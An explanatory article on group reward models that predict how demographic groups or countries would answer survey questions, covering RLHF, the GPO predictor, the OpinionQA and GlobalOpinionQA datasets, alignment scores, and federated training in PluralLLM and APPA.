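# Reward models that predict how demographic groups would rate language model responses

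## What a group reward model is and what it is for

A group reward model is a small model that estimates what share of a group would choose each possible answer to a question. A *group* is any set of people that researchers treat as one unit, such as the residents of one country or US adults without a high-school diploma. The shares form the group's *preference distribution*, and the model that estimates them is called a *group predictor*. Developers can use these estimates to train a large language model to give answers closer to those the group would give.

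Group predictors replace the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training language models on human judgments.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model trained only to continue internet text does not reliably follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure OpenAI used to correct this in GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and trained GPT-3 further on those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses to each prompt. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of responses, so ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons.

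The comparisons train the reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two responses matches the odds that a person would prefer one to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r is the reward. People are equally likely to choose either response when the rewards are equal, and they choose the first 80% of the time when its reward is 1.39 higher. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a single quality, the same for everyone, and that people perceive it with some noise.

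In the last step the language model, now called the *policy*, writes responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores them without any person reading them. An algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes responses that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far any single update can go. The quantity it raises is the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

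for prompts x and responses y. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Without such a penalty the policy can drift towards responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

In this last step, the policy therefore learns about people only through the reward model, which reflects the preferences of whoever made the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

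### How one reward model averages two groups

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its operator asks users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and always prefer answer A, which leaves out the grant, while the other 20% always prefer answer B, which explains it.

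The reward model receives the choices but not the incomes. Its best fit is a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of A, so it predicts that any given user will prefer A with probability 0.8. This is wrong for both groups, because the true probability is 1 for the high-income users and 0 for the rest.

The reinforcement learning step then makes the result more lopsided. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that the best policy under the objective above raises the population's preferences to the power 1/β. If users prefer answer A to answer B by 80 to 20, the starting model is equally likely to write either, and β is 0.1, the odds of A over B become 4 to the tenth power. That is roughly a million to one, so the policy gives answer A 99.9999% of the time. A real training run may stop short of this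 optimum, but the paper gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, which strongly favors the majority answer. With β at 1, the policy would reproduce the 80/20 split but still could not match each user to the answer they need.

The reward model averages people's votes, not how much they benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to such mixed data ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one, which does not depend on how much each person gains or loses. If reading about the grant makes an answer one unit less useful to a high-income user and ten units more useful to a low-income user, answer B is better on average by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but the reward model still scores A higher.

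Some disagreement between raters should be averaged out. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in one widely used preference dataset, and that much of this is probably random error, which a majority vote corrects. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their contractors were interchangeable. Reward models trained on four fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. The drop is small, but OpenAI had picked these contractors with a screening test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the choices of one public would predict those of another. Averaging becomes a problem when the disagreement is between different groups of people, as in the grant example.

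It is also hard to separate the groups afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review of preference learning, cites a proof that pairwise comparisons of responses cannot reveal the mix of preferences among annotators of different types; doing so requires rankings of three or more. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids this problem by proposing a small set of reward functions that together account for the conflicting judgments, without assigning anyone to a group. In work on group predictors, researchers instead name the groups in advance and start from each group's own answers.

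Predicting each group's ratings separately does not determine how much weight each group should get. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to argue that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral, though it acknowledges that the theorem does not formally apply to RLHF. Separate predictions do at least require someone to choose an *aggregation rule*, the formula that combines the groups' rewards into one number, and that person can defend the choice openly.

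### What goes into a group predictor and what comes out

The design used in this line of work comes from Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, usually shortened to GPO. Consider a survey question on whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, too little, or about the right amount, with a fourth option for people who don't know or refuse to answer. To predict how Nigerians would respond, one gives the predictor three things:

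- the question;
- its four options;
- a few other questions for which the Nigerian answer shares are already known, called *context examples*.

The network outputs a probability for each option, such as 0.30, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20 (invented figures). The input does not contain the word "Nigeria". Only the context examples indicate which group the prediction is for, so replacing them with Japanese answers makes the same network produce a prediction for Japan.

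Researchers have so far tested group predictors on fixed lists of options, whereas an ordinary reward model can score any text. Zhao and colleagues treat each survey option as a language model's response to the question, and the share of the group that chose it as the group's preference for that response. In these experiments, predicting how a group would rate a response therefore means predicting what share of its members would choose that option. They also outline versions for free text, trained on ratings or comparisons, but leave testing on longer responses to later work.

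A distance measure turns the prediction into a reward by scoring how close the predicted shares are to the shares the policy gives for the same options.

Papers in this area call the predictor "lightweight". GPO's predictor, for example, is a transformer, the same type of network as a language model, but it has only six layers and four attention heads. By comparison, the reward model of Ouyang and colleagues had 6 billion parameters. GPO's predictor takes stored embeddings as input rather than words. A full-size language model, with 7 or 13 billion parameters in the experiments, computes these embeddings once, converting each pair of question and option into a list of numbers.

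The alternatives are to fine-tune a whole language model or train a separate full-size reward model for each group, and both require more training with every group added. When Zhao and colleagues tried both on individual people instead of groups, they had to use only one of 15 surveys because training for about a thousand people was impractical. A third option, fine-tuning one language model to use context examples from any group, took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO on the same type of processor. GPO needs only a handful of known answers to handle a new group, with no retraining.

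The compute saving depends on the fixed list of questions. With free text, the large model would have to embed every response the policy wrote, and the small predictor would no longer account for most of the compute.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Researchers call the attempt to respect differing preferences *pluralistic alignment*. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) identifies three aims that the phrase covers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

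A model might cover the range of reasonable views. On a question about access, for example, it would explain the case for expanding access broadly, for expanding it with exemptions and for keeping it as it is. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to train a single small model to do this.

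A model might instead follow a stated perspective, which is called steerable pluralism. For example, if it is asked to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should reason from that priority throughout.

Or a model might give each answer as often as the population does. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in those proportions. This is called distributional pluralism, and a group predictor is meant to achieve it for one group at a time.

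Sorensen and colleagues discuss GPO under steerable pluralism, as does *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). This is reasonable because one steers the predictor to a group by changing its context examples. However, the predictor succeeds if its predicted shares match the group's real ones, which is a distributional test.

The test means little unless it specifies whose shares the model should predict. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still correctly predicts 50% for the whole population.

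Matching the share of people who would give each answer has limits even as an ideal. Sorensen and colleagues observe that a model that did this would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and that nobody knows those shares for many open-ended questions. Surveys with fixed options avoid the second problem, which helps explain why work on group predictors relies on them.

### From GPO to APPA

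Zhao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the predictor in 2023 and noted that it could serve as the reward model in PPO. In *PluralLLM* (March 2025), Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, at the University of California, Irvine, trained the same kind of predictor by federated learning, in which each group keeps its answers private and sends only updated model parameters to a central server. In December 2025, the same three researchers used the predictor in PPO in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, which compares several aggregation rules. Their April 2026 paper, *APPA* (Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment), develops one of those rules further and applies it to more language models and a second survey dataset.

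Unlike the predictors, the policy in the two most recent studies has to estimate how strongly "a typical group" would favour each option, and its prompt names no group. It therefore gives one set of shares per question, and every group's predictor scores that same set. Where the groups disagree, no single answer can match them all, however accurate the predictors are.

The value of a group predictor depends partly on whether it captures the differences between groups. People in different countries often answer a survey question in broadly similar ways, so a predictor that gave every group the same average answer shares could look accurate while missing those differences.

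Another question is whether a group reward model's predictions can replace the group's own feedback. In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues use a predictor because each country answered only some of the survey questions. They call its output a proxy "ground truth" and use it both to reward the policy during training and to score it afterwards. If the predictor is wrong about a group, the policy learns the error and still scores well.

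## How survey answers become a group's preference probabilities

Group predictors learn preference distributions from opinion polls. The work from GPO to APPA uses two datasets, OpinionQA for groups within the United States and GlobalOpinionQA for whole countries.

Both datasets were built to measure whose opinions a language model's answers resemble. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA as a probe and not as "a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", partly because a model that matched human opinion perfectly would also reproduce human biases. Group predictors are trained to match the same data, so choices such as how to count a refusal now affect what a model learns.

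### Who answered the questions

OpinionQA contains 1,498 questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran on its American Trends Panel between April 2017 and July 2021. Pew recruits the panel's roughly 10,000 members by writing to randomly chosen US addresses and pays them to take part. Each poll covered a broad topic, such as guns, privacy or family life, and had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents.

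Panel members also report twelve facts about themselves, including their age, religion, income and party. Each answer defines a group, such as "aged 65 or over" or "Republican", and Santurkar and colleagues analyse 60 of these groups. The dataset combines Republicans from all the polls into one group, but those who answered a 2017 question are not the same people as those who answered a 2021 question, because the polls span four years and Pew invites only part of the panel to each.

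Zhao and colleagues kept 22 of these groups and 500 of the questions, a selection that Santurkar and colleagues had already made for a test of their own. The groups are:

- people in the Northeast and in the South;
- college graduates and people who did not finish high school;
- men and women;
- liberals, moderates and conservatives;
- people with family incomes above $100,000 and below $30,000;
- Democrats and Republicans;
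- Black, White, Asian and Hispanic people;
- Protestants, Jews, Hindus, Muslims and atheists.

These groups often disagree on the 500 questions, so the questions suit a test of whether a predictor can tell groups apart. But a predictor's scores on them may not indicate how well it would do on ordinary survey questions, where groups differ less.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Both surveys aim for nationally representative samples, and the World Values Survey requires at least 1,200 adults per country. Durmus and colleagues treat each country as a group and acknowledge that averaging its answers hides any disagreement within it. Answers can differ widely between countries.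 When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans chose the economy, compared with 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians.

To save computation, Zhao and colleagues used 14 of the 138 countries: Nigeria, Egypt, India, China, Japan, Germany, France, Spain, the United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina, Australia and New Zealand. They count 2,554 questions, two fewer than the original total. All the text is in English, so the predictor never receives the wording that a respondent in Japan or Brazil heard.

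### From answers to targets

One OpinionQA question asks how enthusiastic people are about the development of driverless vehicles. Suppose that 200 members of a group answered it, and that all of them count equally. The question then produces four training items, each consisting of the question, one option and a target (the counts are invented):

| Question paired with | People who chose it | Target |
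|---|---|---|
| Very enthusiastic | 80 | 0.4 |
| Somewhat enthusiastic | 60 | 0.3 |
| Not too enthusiastic | 40 | 0.2 |
| Not at all enthusiastic | 20 | 0.1 |

The four targets sum to one and form the group's preference distribution for this question. Another group has the same four items but different targets.

When Zhao and colleagues divide a group's data into context examples and questions to predict, they keep all of a question's options together. Otherwise, if the context included three of the four shares above, the predictor could subtract them from 1 to get the last, 0.1.

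A target does not show how many people it is based on. Eight people out of 20 give the same target, 0.4, as 80 out of 200, although the smaller sample is much less reliable.

### Weights and refusals

A sample rarely has the same make-up as the population, so pollsters give more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Suppose 70% of the women in a poll are graduates, compared with 40% of women in the population, and 80% of the graduates and 50% of the non-graduates support a proposal. The unweighted estimate of women's support is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Weighting graduates and non-graduates by their population shares gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62.

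Santurkar and colleagues use Pew's weights, scaled to add up to one across the group. A group's share for an option is the sum of the weights of the members who chose it. In the formula that Durmus and colleagues give for GlobalOpinionQA, a country's share is the number of people who chose the option divided by the number who answered the question. If a sample has too many city-dwellers, this unweighted formula gives their answers too much influence on the target.

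The datasets also treat refusals differently. Santurkar and colleagues leave them out and rescale the other options to sum to one. This changes little, because respondents refused only about 1.5% of the time. In GlobalOpinionQA, "DK/Refused" (don't know or refused) is an ordinary option, and under a prompt printed in *APPA*, the policy must give it a share too.

Whether "don't know" counts as an option matters when many people have no opinion. In a hypothetical example, people who hold a view split 60 to 40 in two countries, but 5% of the first country and 30% of the second answer "don't know". If "don't know" counts as an option, the shares are 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05 in the first country and 0.42, 0.28 and 0.30 in the second. If it is excluded, the shares are 0.60 and 0.40 in both.

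### Groups that overlap

A Republican Protestant man from the South belongs to at least four of the 22 US groups, and his answers count in each. Wu and Bodhwani point out that one can combine group distributions into a population figure only if every person belongs to exactly one group. Combining the distributions for men and women, weighted by group size, therefore gives a figure for the US public. Combining all 22 groups does not, because they count some people several times and include no group for, say, Midwesterners or political independents. A plain average over the 14 countries doesn't represent their combined population either, because it gives New Zealand as much weight as India.

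Overlap also makes a new group's preferences easier to predict. Zhao and colleagues train the predictor on some groups and test it on others, but the test groups share respondents with the training groups. If "conservative" is a training group and "Republican" is a test group, many respondents contribute to both.

### Questions that a country never answered

Durmus and colleagues can compute a country's shares only for questions that someone there answered. Pew chooses which questions to ask in each country, so GlobalOpinionQA has no answers for many country-question pairs. In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues fill these gaps with a predictor's estimates.

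Nobody can directly check an estimate of how a group would have answered a question it was never asked. Researchers can hide known answers and test the predictor on those, but the real gaps are not random. Nigerian opinion may be unusually hard to infer from other answers when Pew chose to ask a question only in Europe.

The gaps also complicate comparisons between countries. If each country's score covers only the questions answered there, the predictor could score lower for Egypt than for Germany because Egypt's questions were harder, not because it is worse at predicting Egyptians' answers.

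### The alignment score

Researchers compare a predicted distribution with the real one using an *alignment score*, which is one minus a distance between the two, averaged over questions. A perfect match scores 1. For each dataset, Zhao and colleagues use the same distance as its creators.

OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance, which suits options that have an order. It treats the shares as piles of sand and measures the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps. For N options in order,

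W = |F₁(1) − F₂(1)| + … + |F₁(N−1) − F₂(N−1)|

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here F(k) is the total share of the first k options. Dividing by N − 1, the number of steps from the first option to the last, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

In the driverless-vehicle example, the target is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A prediction of (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) places 0.1 of the group at "not at all enthusiastic" instead of "very enthusiastic", three steps away. The distance is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.90. If the misplaced 0.1 were only one step away, the score would be 0.97.

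Some questions end with an option such as "neither good nor bad", which Santurkar and colleagues place in the middle of the scale. "Very good", "very bad" and "neither" become 1, 2 and 1.5. The scale then has a length of 1, so the divisor must be 1. Following the formula literally and dividing by N − 1 = 2 would make scores below 0.5 impossible.

GlobalOpinionQA uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order. It compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

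JS divergence = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

JS distance = √(JS divergence)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over options of p × log₂(p/m). With base-2 logarithms, both quantities range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

Zhao and colleagues chose this distance because the answer options in GlobalOpinionQA generally have no order and the dataset supplies no positions for them. But in both sample questions that Durmus and colleagues print, the options run from strong agreement to strong disagreement. If everyone in a country agreed strongly with such a question, a prediction of "agree" would score 0, the same as "disagree strongly".

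The papers use the Jensen-Shannon distance and divergence inconsistently. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa and colleagues name the distance in the text but define it in a footnote as the divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Their printed formula averages this quantity without subtracting it from one, so a perfect predictor would score 0, yet they treat higher scores as better. They say they follow GPO's score, so the formula is probably missing a "one minus", but it is unclear whether their results use the distance or the divergence.

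*APPA* defines the score as one minus the divergence. The divergence is the square of the distance, so it makes errors look smaller. On a single question, a score of 0.86 by APPA's formula corresponds to 1 − √0.14, or 0.63, by GPO's, so scores from the two papers are not comparable, even on the same dataset.

### Why poor predictions score well

Even bad predictions get high scores. The table compares four predictions with the target (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1):

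| Prediction | 1 − Wasserstein distance / 3 | 1 − JS distance | 1 − JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Uniform guess (0.25 for each option) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Reversed order (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Everyone picks the favourite (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

A uniform guess, which uses no information about the group or the question, scores 0.83 on the Wasserstein measure. The slightly wrong prediction scores 0.90, so it closes only 40% of the gap between that guess and a perfect match. A prediction that gets the group's preferences exactly backwards still scores 0.67.

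All three measures favour predictions that spread the shares across the options. The last prediction in the table correctly names the most popular option, but scores well below a uniform guess. Real models showed a similar pattern in Santurkar and colleagues' tests of two OpenAI models. The 175-billion-parameter text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 0.99, and scored between 0.66 and 0.72 against five groups, from very conservative to very liberal. The much weaker ada, with 350 million parameters, scored between 0.79 and 0.82 against the same groups. A high score can therefore result from spreading probability across the options rather than from accurate information about the group's opinions.

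An alignment score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Santurkar and colleagues therefore scored groups of people against each other, and found that most of the models they tested matched the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. For a group predictor, the easiest baseline to beat is a uniform guess. The pooled-average baseline, which assigns every group the average answer shares across all groups, is harder to beat because it already reflects what the groups have in common.

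### Sampling error

The targets are only estimates. Suppose a group is evenly split between two options and a pollster interviews 100 of its members at random. The share who choose the first option has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, and its average distance from 0.5 is about 0.8 times that, or 0.04. A perfect predictor would predict 0.5, so it would miss the recorded share by about 0.04 on average and get an average Wasserstein score of about 0.96 instead of 1.

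The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, from about 0.08 for 25 people to about 0.012 for 1,200. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that narrower groups have fewer respondents. A religion with 1% of respondents would have about 25 people in OpinionQA's smallest poll and 100 in its largest.

Weights increase the error, because they make the result depend more on some people than on others. If half of 100 respondents count double, the sample is only as informative as 90 people with equal weights.

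These errors are large enough to affect how GPO's results should be read. In one set of OpinionQA experiments, its average score for held-out groups ranged from 0.92 to 0.946. Even a perfect predictor would average about 0.95 for a group with 40 respondents and the four-option target used above. For a small group such as Hindus, much of the apparent error could therefore be survey noise. Noise is a much weaker explanation for men or Republicans, because each poll includes hundreds or thousands of them.

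A predictor can also beat this limit without knowing more about the group. If the Hindus in one poll happen to be unusually liberal for Hindus, their answers will skew liberal on both the context examples and the question being predicted. The predictor can learn this skew from the context examples and reproduce it, which improves its score but makes it less accurate about Hindus in general.

Sampling error is a minor problem for countries. With 1,200 respondents, it would lower a perfect predictor's Jensen-Shannon score by about 0.01 on an evenly split two-option question and about 0.02 on a five-option question. GPO scores about 0.80 on GlobalOpinionQA, so most of its shortfall must have another cause.

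## How the predictor works and is trained

Groups answer the same survey question differently, so GPO's network has to learn how to use a few examples from any group to predict that group's other answers. Researchers call this *meta-learning* because the network learns a general way of learning from small datasets.

*Transformer Neural Processes* (Nguyen and Grover, 2022) introduced this design to fit curves and fill in missing parts of images. The GPO paper adapts it to surveys by treating each country as a curve. The country's known shares are points on the curve, and the network estimates the remaining points.

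### Turning questions and answers into tokens

A transformer processes a sequence of *tokens*, each of which is a list of numbers. In a language model, a token usually represents a word or part of a word, but in GPO each token represents a whole question together with one of its options and the share of the group that chose that option.

To make a token, Zhao and colleagues run the question followed by the option through a language model, which produces an embedding for each word or part of a word. With Alpaca-7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. They average these embeddings into a single list and add the group's share to the end. In the driverless-vehicle example, the token for "very enthusiastic" is the averaged embedding followed by 0.4. For options whose share the network has to predict, the token ends in 0.

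The share must be in the same token as the text. Nguyen and Grover tried a version of their network that never processed an input together with its known value. Its typical error on new curves was 0.304, compared with 0.177 for the normal design, because it could not identify which curve the known points came from.

Using embeddings also keeps the sequence short. If a question and an option together take 30 tokens (words or parts of words), 100 context items would take 3,000 tokens as plain text but only 100 in GPO. A transformer compares tokens in pairs, so this cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 900.

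### How a prediction draws on the context

Each layer of a transformer uses *attention* to update a token with information from other tokens. The network computes three lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. When it updates token i, the weight it gives to token j is

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

Here qᵢ · kⱼ measures how well token i's query matches token j's key. The sum covers every token m that token i can draw on. The update averages the other tokens' values using these weights.

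For example, suppose that a target token has a match of 2 with one context token and 0 with another. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the values were the known shares, say 0.5 and 0.1, the update would be 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.45. In this simplified form, attention predicts a share by averaging the shares of similar options, giving more weight to closer matches. The full network can learn more complicated relationships, such as that groups that favour one policy tend to reject another.

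Zhao and colleagues remove the standard transformer's positional encodings, which language models use to represent word order. The order of the survey questions in the context should not affect a prediction, and removing the encodings ensures that it doesn't.

The network also uses a mask that limits which tokens can draw on which. Context tokens draw on each other, while target tokens draw on the context tokens but not on other targets. The prediction for one question therefore does not depend on which other questions the network is predicting at the same time. The mask also keeps the network from mistaking the placeholder zeros for data. A context token also ends in 0 if nobody in the group chose that option, but that zero is real data, and other tokens can use it.

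### From raw scores to shares

The network produces a raw score for each option. A softmax then turns the scores for one question into shares that sum to one:

share of option k = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

Here s is a raw score and K is the number of options. For the question about Germany's influence in the European Union, raw scores of 1.2, 0.1, 1.5 and 0.8 would give shares of 0.30, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20.

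The options of a question affect one another only in this last step, so the ratio between two predicted shares does not depend on which other options the pollster offers. Without "don't know", the other three shares in the example would rise to 0.37, 0.12 and 0.50, and "too much" would still be three times as popular as "too little". Among real respondents, the ratio can change. An added option, "about the right amount", may attract many people who would have chosen "too little" and few who would have chosen "too much". In Zhao and colleagues' formula, each embedding covers the question and one option, so the predictor could allow for this only if the text of the question listed all the options.

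Zhao and colleagues also tried versions in which the predictions depend on each other, and found no noticeable improvement. Nguyen and Grover had a similar result with curves. Their version that predicts one point at a time, using earlier predictions for later ones, had a typical error of 0.178, against 0.177 for the version that GPO adapts. The one-at-a-time version's uncertainty estimates were better, but it took 337 seconds to make the same predictions, instead of 2.75.

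### The training loop and the loss

Once the embeddings are stored, training repeats five steps:

1. Choose one of the training groups at random.
2. Choose how many context items to use.
3. Split the group's data at random into context items and targets.
4. Predict the shares of the targets.
5. Compare the predictions with the real shares and adjust the network's weights.

The language model itself does not change. The measure of success in the last step is

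L(θ) = average of Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, context; θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, xᵢ is the embedding of a target and yᵢ is its real share. The sum covers all the targets in one split, and the average covers the random choices of group and split. A better network gives the real shares a higher probability, so training should increase L. The instruction in the published algorithm is to minimise L, which must refer to −L.

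Zhao and colleagues do not specify the probability distribution p. Nguyen and Grover use a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the prediction ŷ and with a width of σ:

log p = −(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) − log σ − constant

If σ stays the same, increasing this quantity means reducing the squared error, so missing a share by 0.2 adds four times as much to the loss as missing it by 0.1. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this kind of loss ignores the order of the options. Zhao and colleagues still use the alignment score on validation data to decide when to stop training.

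In the experiments, each training step uses between 10 and 100 context items, so the network learns to work with different amounts of information. Zhao and colleagues use "sample" for both a question-option pair and a whole question. If they mean pairs here, 100 items would cover only about 25 four-option questions.

### Why a new group needs no training

The network has no group-specific weights because the context examples alone identify the group. In every training step, it predicts some of a group's answers from the others, which is the same task it performs for a new group.

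Random splitting produces more combinations than the network can memorise, since there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 context questions out of 500. But all the combinations come from the same few groups. Zhao and colleagues trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups, which is about 6 to 11 countries or about 9 to 18 US groups. Nguyen and Grover, by contrast, generated 16 new curves for every training step.

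Their results suggest when this approach will work on new kinds of data. They trained a network to complete images of handwritten characters from 10 classes and tested it on 37 other classes. Its typical error per pixel rose only from 0.119 to 0.139, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. But when they trained a network on smooth random curves and tested it on regularly repeating curves, its error rose from 0.177 to 0.664. Some older, simpler methods did slightly better than the network on the repeating curves.

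A group predictor should likewise do best when a new group's answers relate to each other in the same way as the training groups' answers. Suppose religious countries in the training data tend to be suspicious of foreign influence. The network may then use answers about religion to predict answers about foreign influence, which would make its predictions less accurate for a religious country that welcomes such influence.

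The network has usually seen the new group's questions during training, because the training loop uses all of each training group's questions and the groups answered many of the same ones. When the network predicts Nigeria's answers to a question about Germany, it has probably trained on several other countries' answers to that question. It can start from those answers and use the Nigerian context to adjust them. This is considerably easier than predicting answers to a question that no group has answered.

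### Size and ablations

Each of the network's six layers has four attention heads (copies of the attention step with their own weights) and a feed-forward part of width 128. Nguyen and Grover's version of the network had 222,082 weights when its inputs were single numbers. GPO needs more weights because its inputs are long embeddings.

Zhao and colleagues tested parts of the design through *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one feature to find out how much it contributes. All of them use Alpaca-7B embeddings and average the results of three runs:

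| Changed version | Groups used for training | GPO's score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 40% | 0.798 | 0.780 |
| Standard transformer | 60% | 0.820 | 0.782 |
| Standard transformer | 80% | 0.799 | 0.772 |
| Embedding of the last token only | 80% | 0.946 | 0.903 |
| Last-token and average embeddings together | 80% | 0.946 | 0.942 |
| Group description added | 40% | 0.920 | 0.900 |
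| Group description added | 60% | 0.926 | 0.916 |
| Group description added | 80% | 0.946 | 0.926 |

The caption for the standard-transformer results names both OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The scores almost certainly come from GlobalOpinionQA, because GPO scores above 0.9 on OpinionQA. The other two ablations use OpinionQA, so their scores can't be compared with these.

#### The standard transformer

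The standard transformer scored between 0.018 and 0.038 lower than GPO. Unlike GPO, it had positional encodings and made each prediction depend on the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues changed both features at once, so the experiment does not show which matters more. GPO's advantage is clearest with 60% of the groups, where the scores varied by only 0.004 between runs.

GPO's score did not rise steadily with more training groups. It was 0.820 when trained on 60% of the countries and 0.799 when trained on 80%. But the test countries also changed, and the 80% split left only about three of them, so its result depends heavily on which countries they were.

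#### The embedding

Using only the last token's embedding reduced the score from 0.946 to 0.903. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the last token captures less of the sentence's meaning. This is plausible because language models learn to use the last token to predict the next word, not to summarise the text.

Averaging has its own drawback, since it can make the options harder to tell apart. In a model such as Alpaca, each word's embedding depends only on that word and the ones before it. The question comes before the option, so its words have the same embeddings whichever option follows. If the question has 27 tokens and the option has three, nine tenths of the average is the same for every option, and the network has to distinguish the options using the remaining tenth. The high scores suggest that this is usually enough.

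#### Descriptions of the group

Zhao and colleagues thought that telling the predictor which group it was predicting might help. They added the embedding of a short text about the group, such as an instruction to answer as a resident of the Northeast, to every token. The score fell by 0.02 with 40% and 80% of the groups and by 0.01 with 60%, though the 0.01 difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

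They attribute this to GPO's small network, which, unlike a language model, lacks general knowledge about groups. The embedding of a text about Hindus may contain some of the language model's knowledge about them, but the predictor has to learn how to use it from 9 to 18 descriptions. They suggest building the predictor from a pretrained language model, which would already have such knowledge.

Lack of knowledge explains why the descriptions did not help, but they also made the predictions worse, and a likely reason is overfitting. Each description identifies one training group exactly, so the network can learn to associate it with that group's answers and pay less attention to the context examples. This fails when a new group has an unfamiliar description. One could test this explanation by predicting the training groups' answers to new questions. If overfitting is the cause, the descriptions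 should improve those predictions.

### Federated training in PluralLLM

GPO's training loop needs every group's data in one place. *Federated learning* avoids this by sending the model to the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting it. Their algorithm, federated averaging, works in rounds:

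1. A central server sends the current model to the participants, known as clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data.
3. The clients send their new weights back.
4. The server averages the weights to produce the model for the next round.

Averaging the weights of several neural networks can produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did better on the full dataset than either of them. In federated averaging, all the clients start each round from the same model.

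In *PluralLLM*, Srewa and colleagues use this algorithm to train GPO's predictor, with each group as one client. The server combines the groups' weights as follows:

θ(next round) = Σ p_g × θ_g

p_g = n_g / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here θ_g stands for the weights after training on group g, and n_g is the size of that group's dataset. Every group then receives the same model. In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues train one such predictor for each dataset and freeze its weights before using it as a reward.

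In Srewa and colleagues' December 2025 paper, each client is a country and holds its members' aggregated preferences. A client's local data therefore come from many people, unlike the data on a phone, which belong to one person and stay on the device. Some organisation must collect and combine individual answers before the federated training begins. In the experiments, Pew had already done this, and the researchers used its data to simulate the clients.

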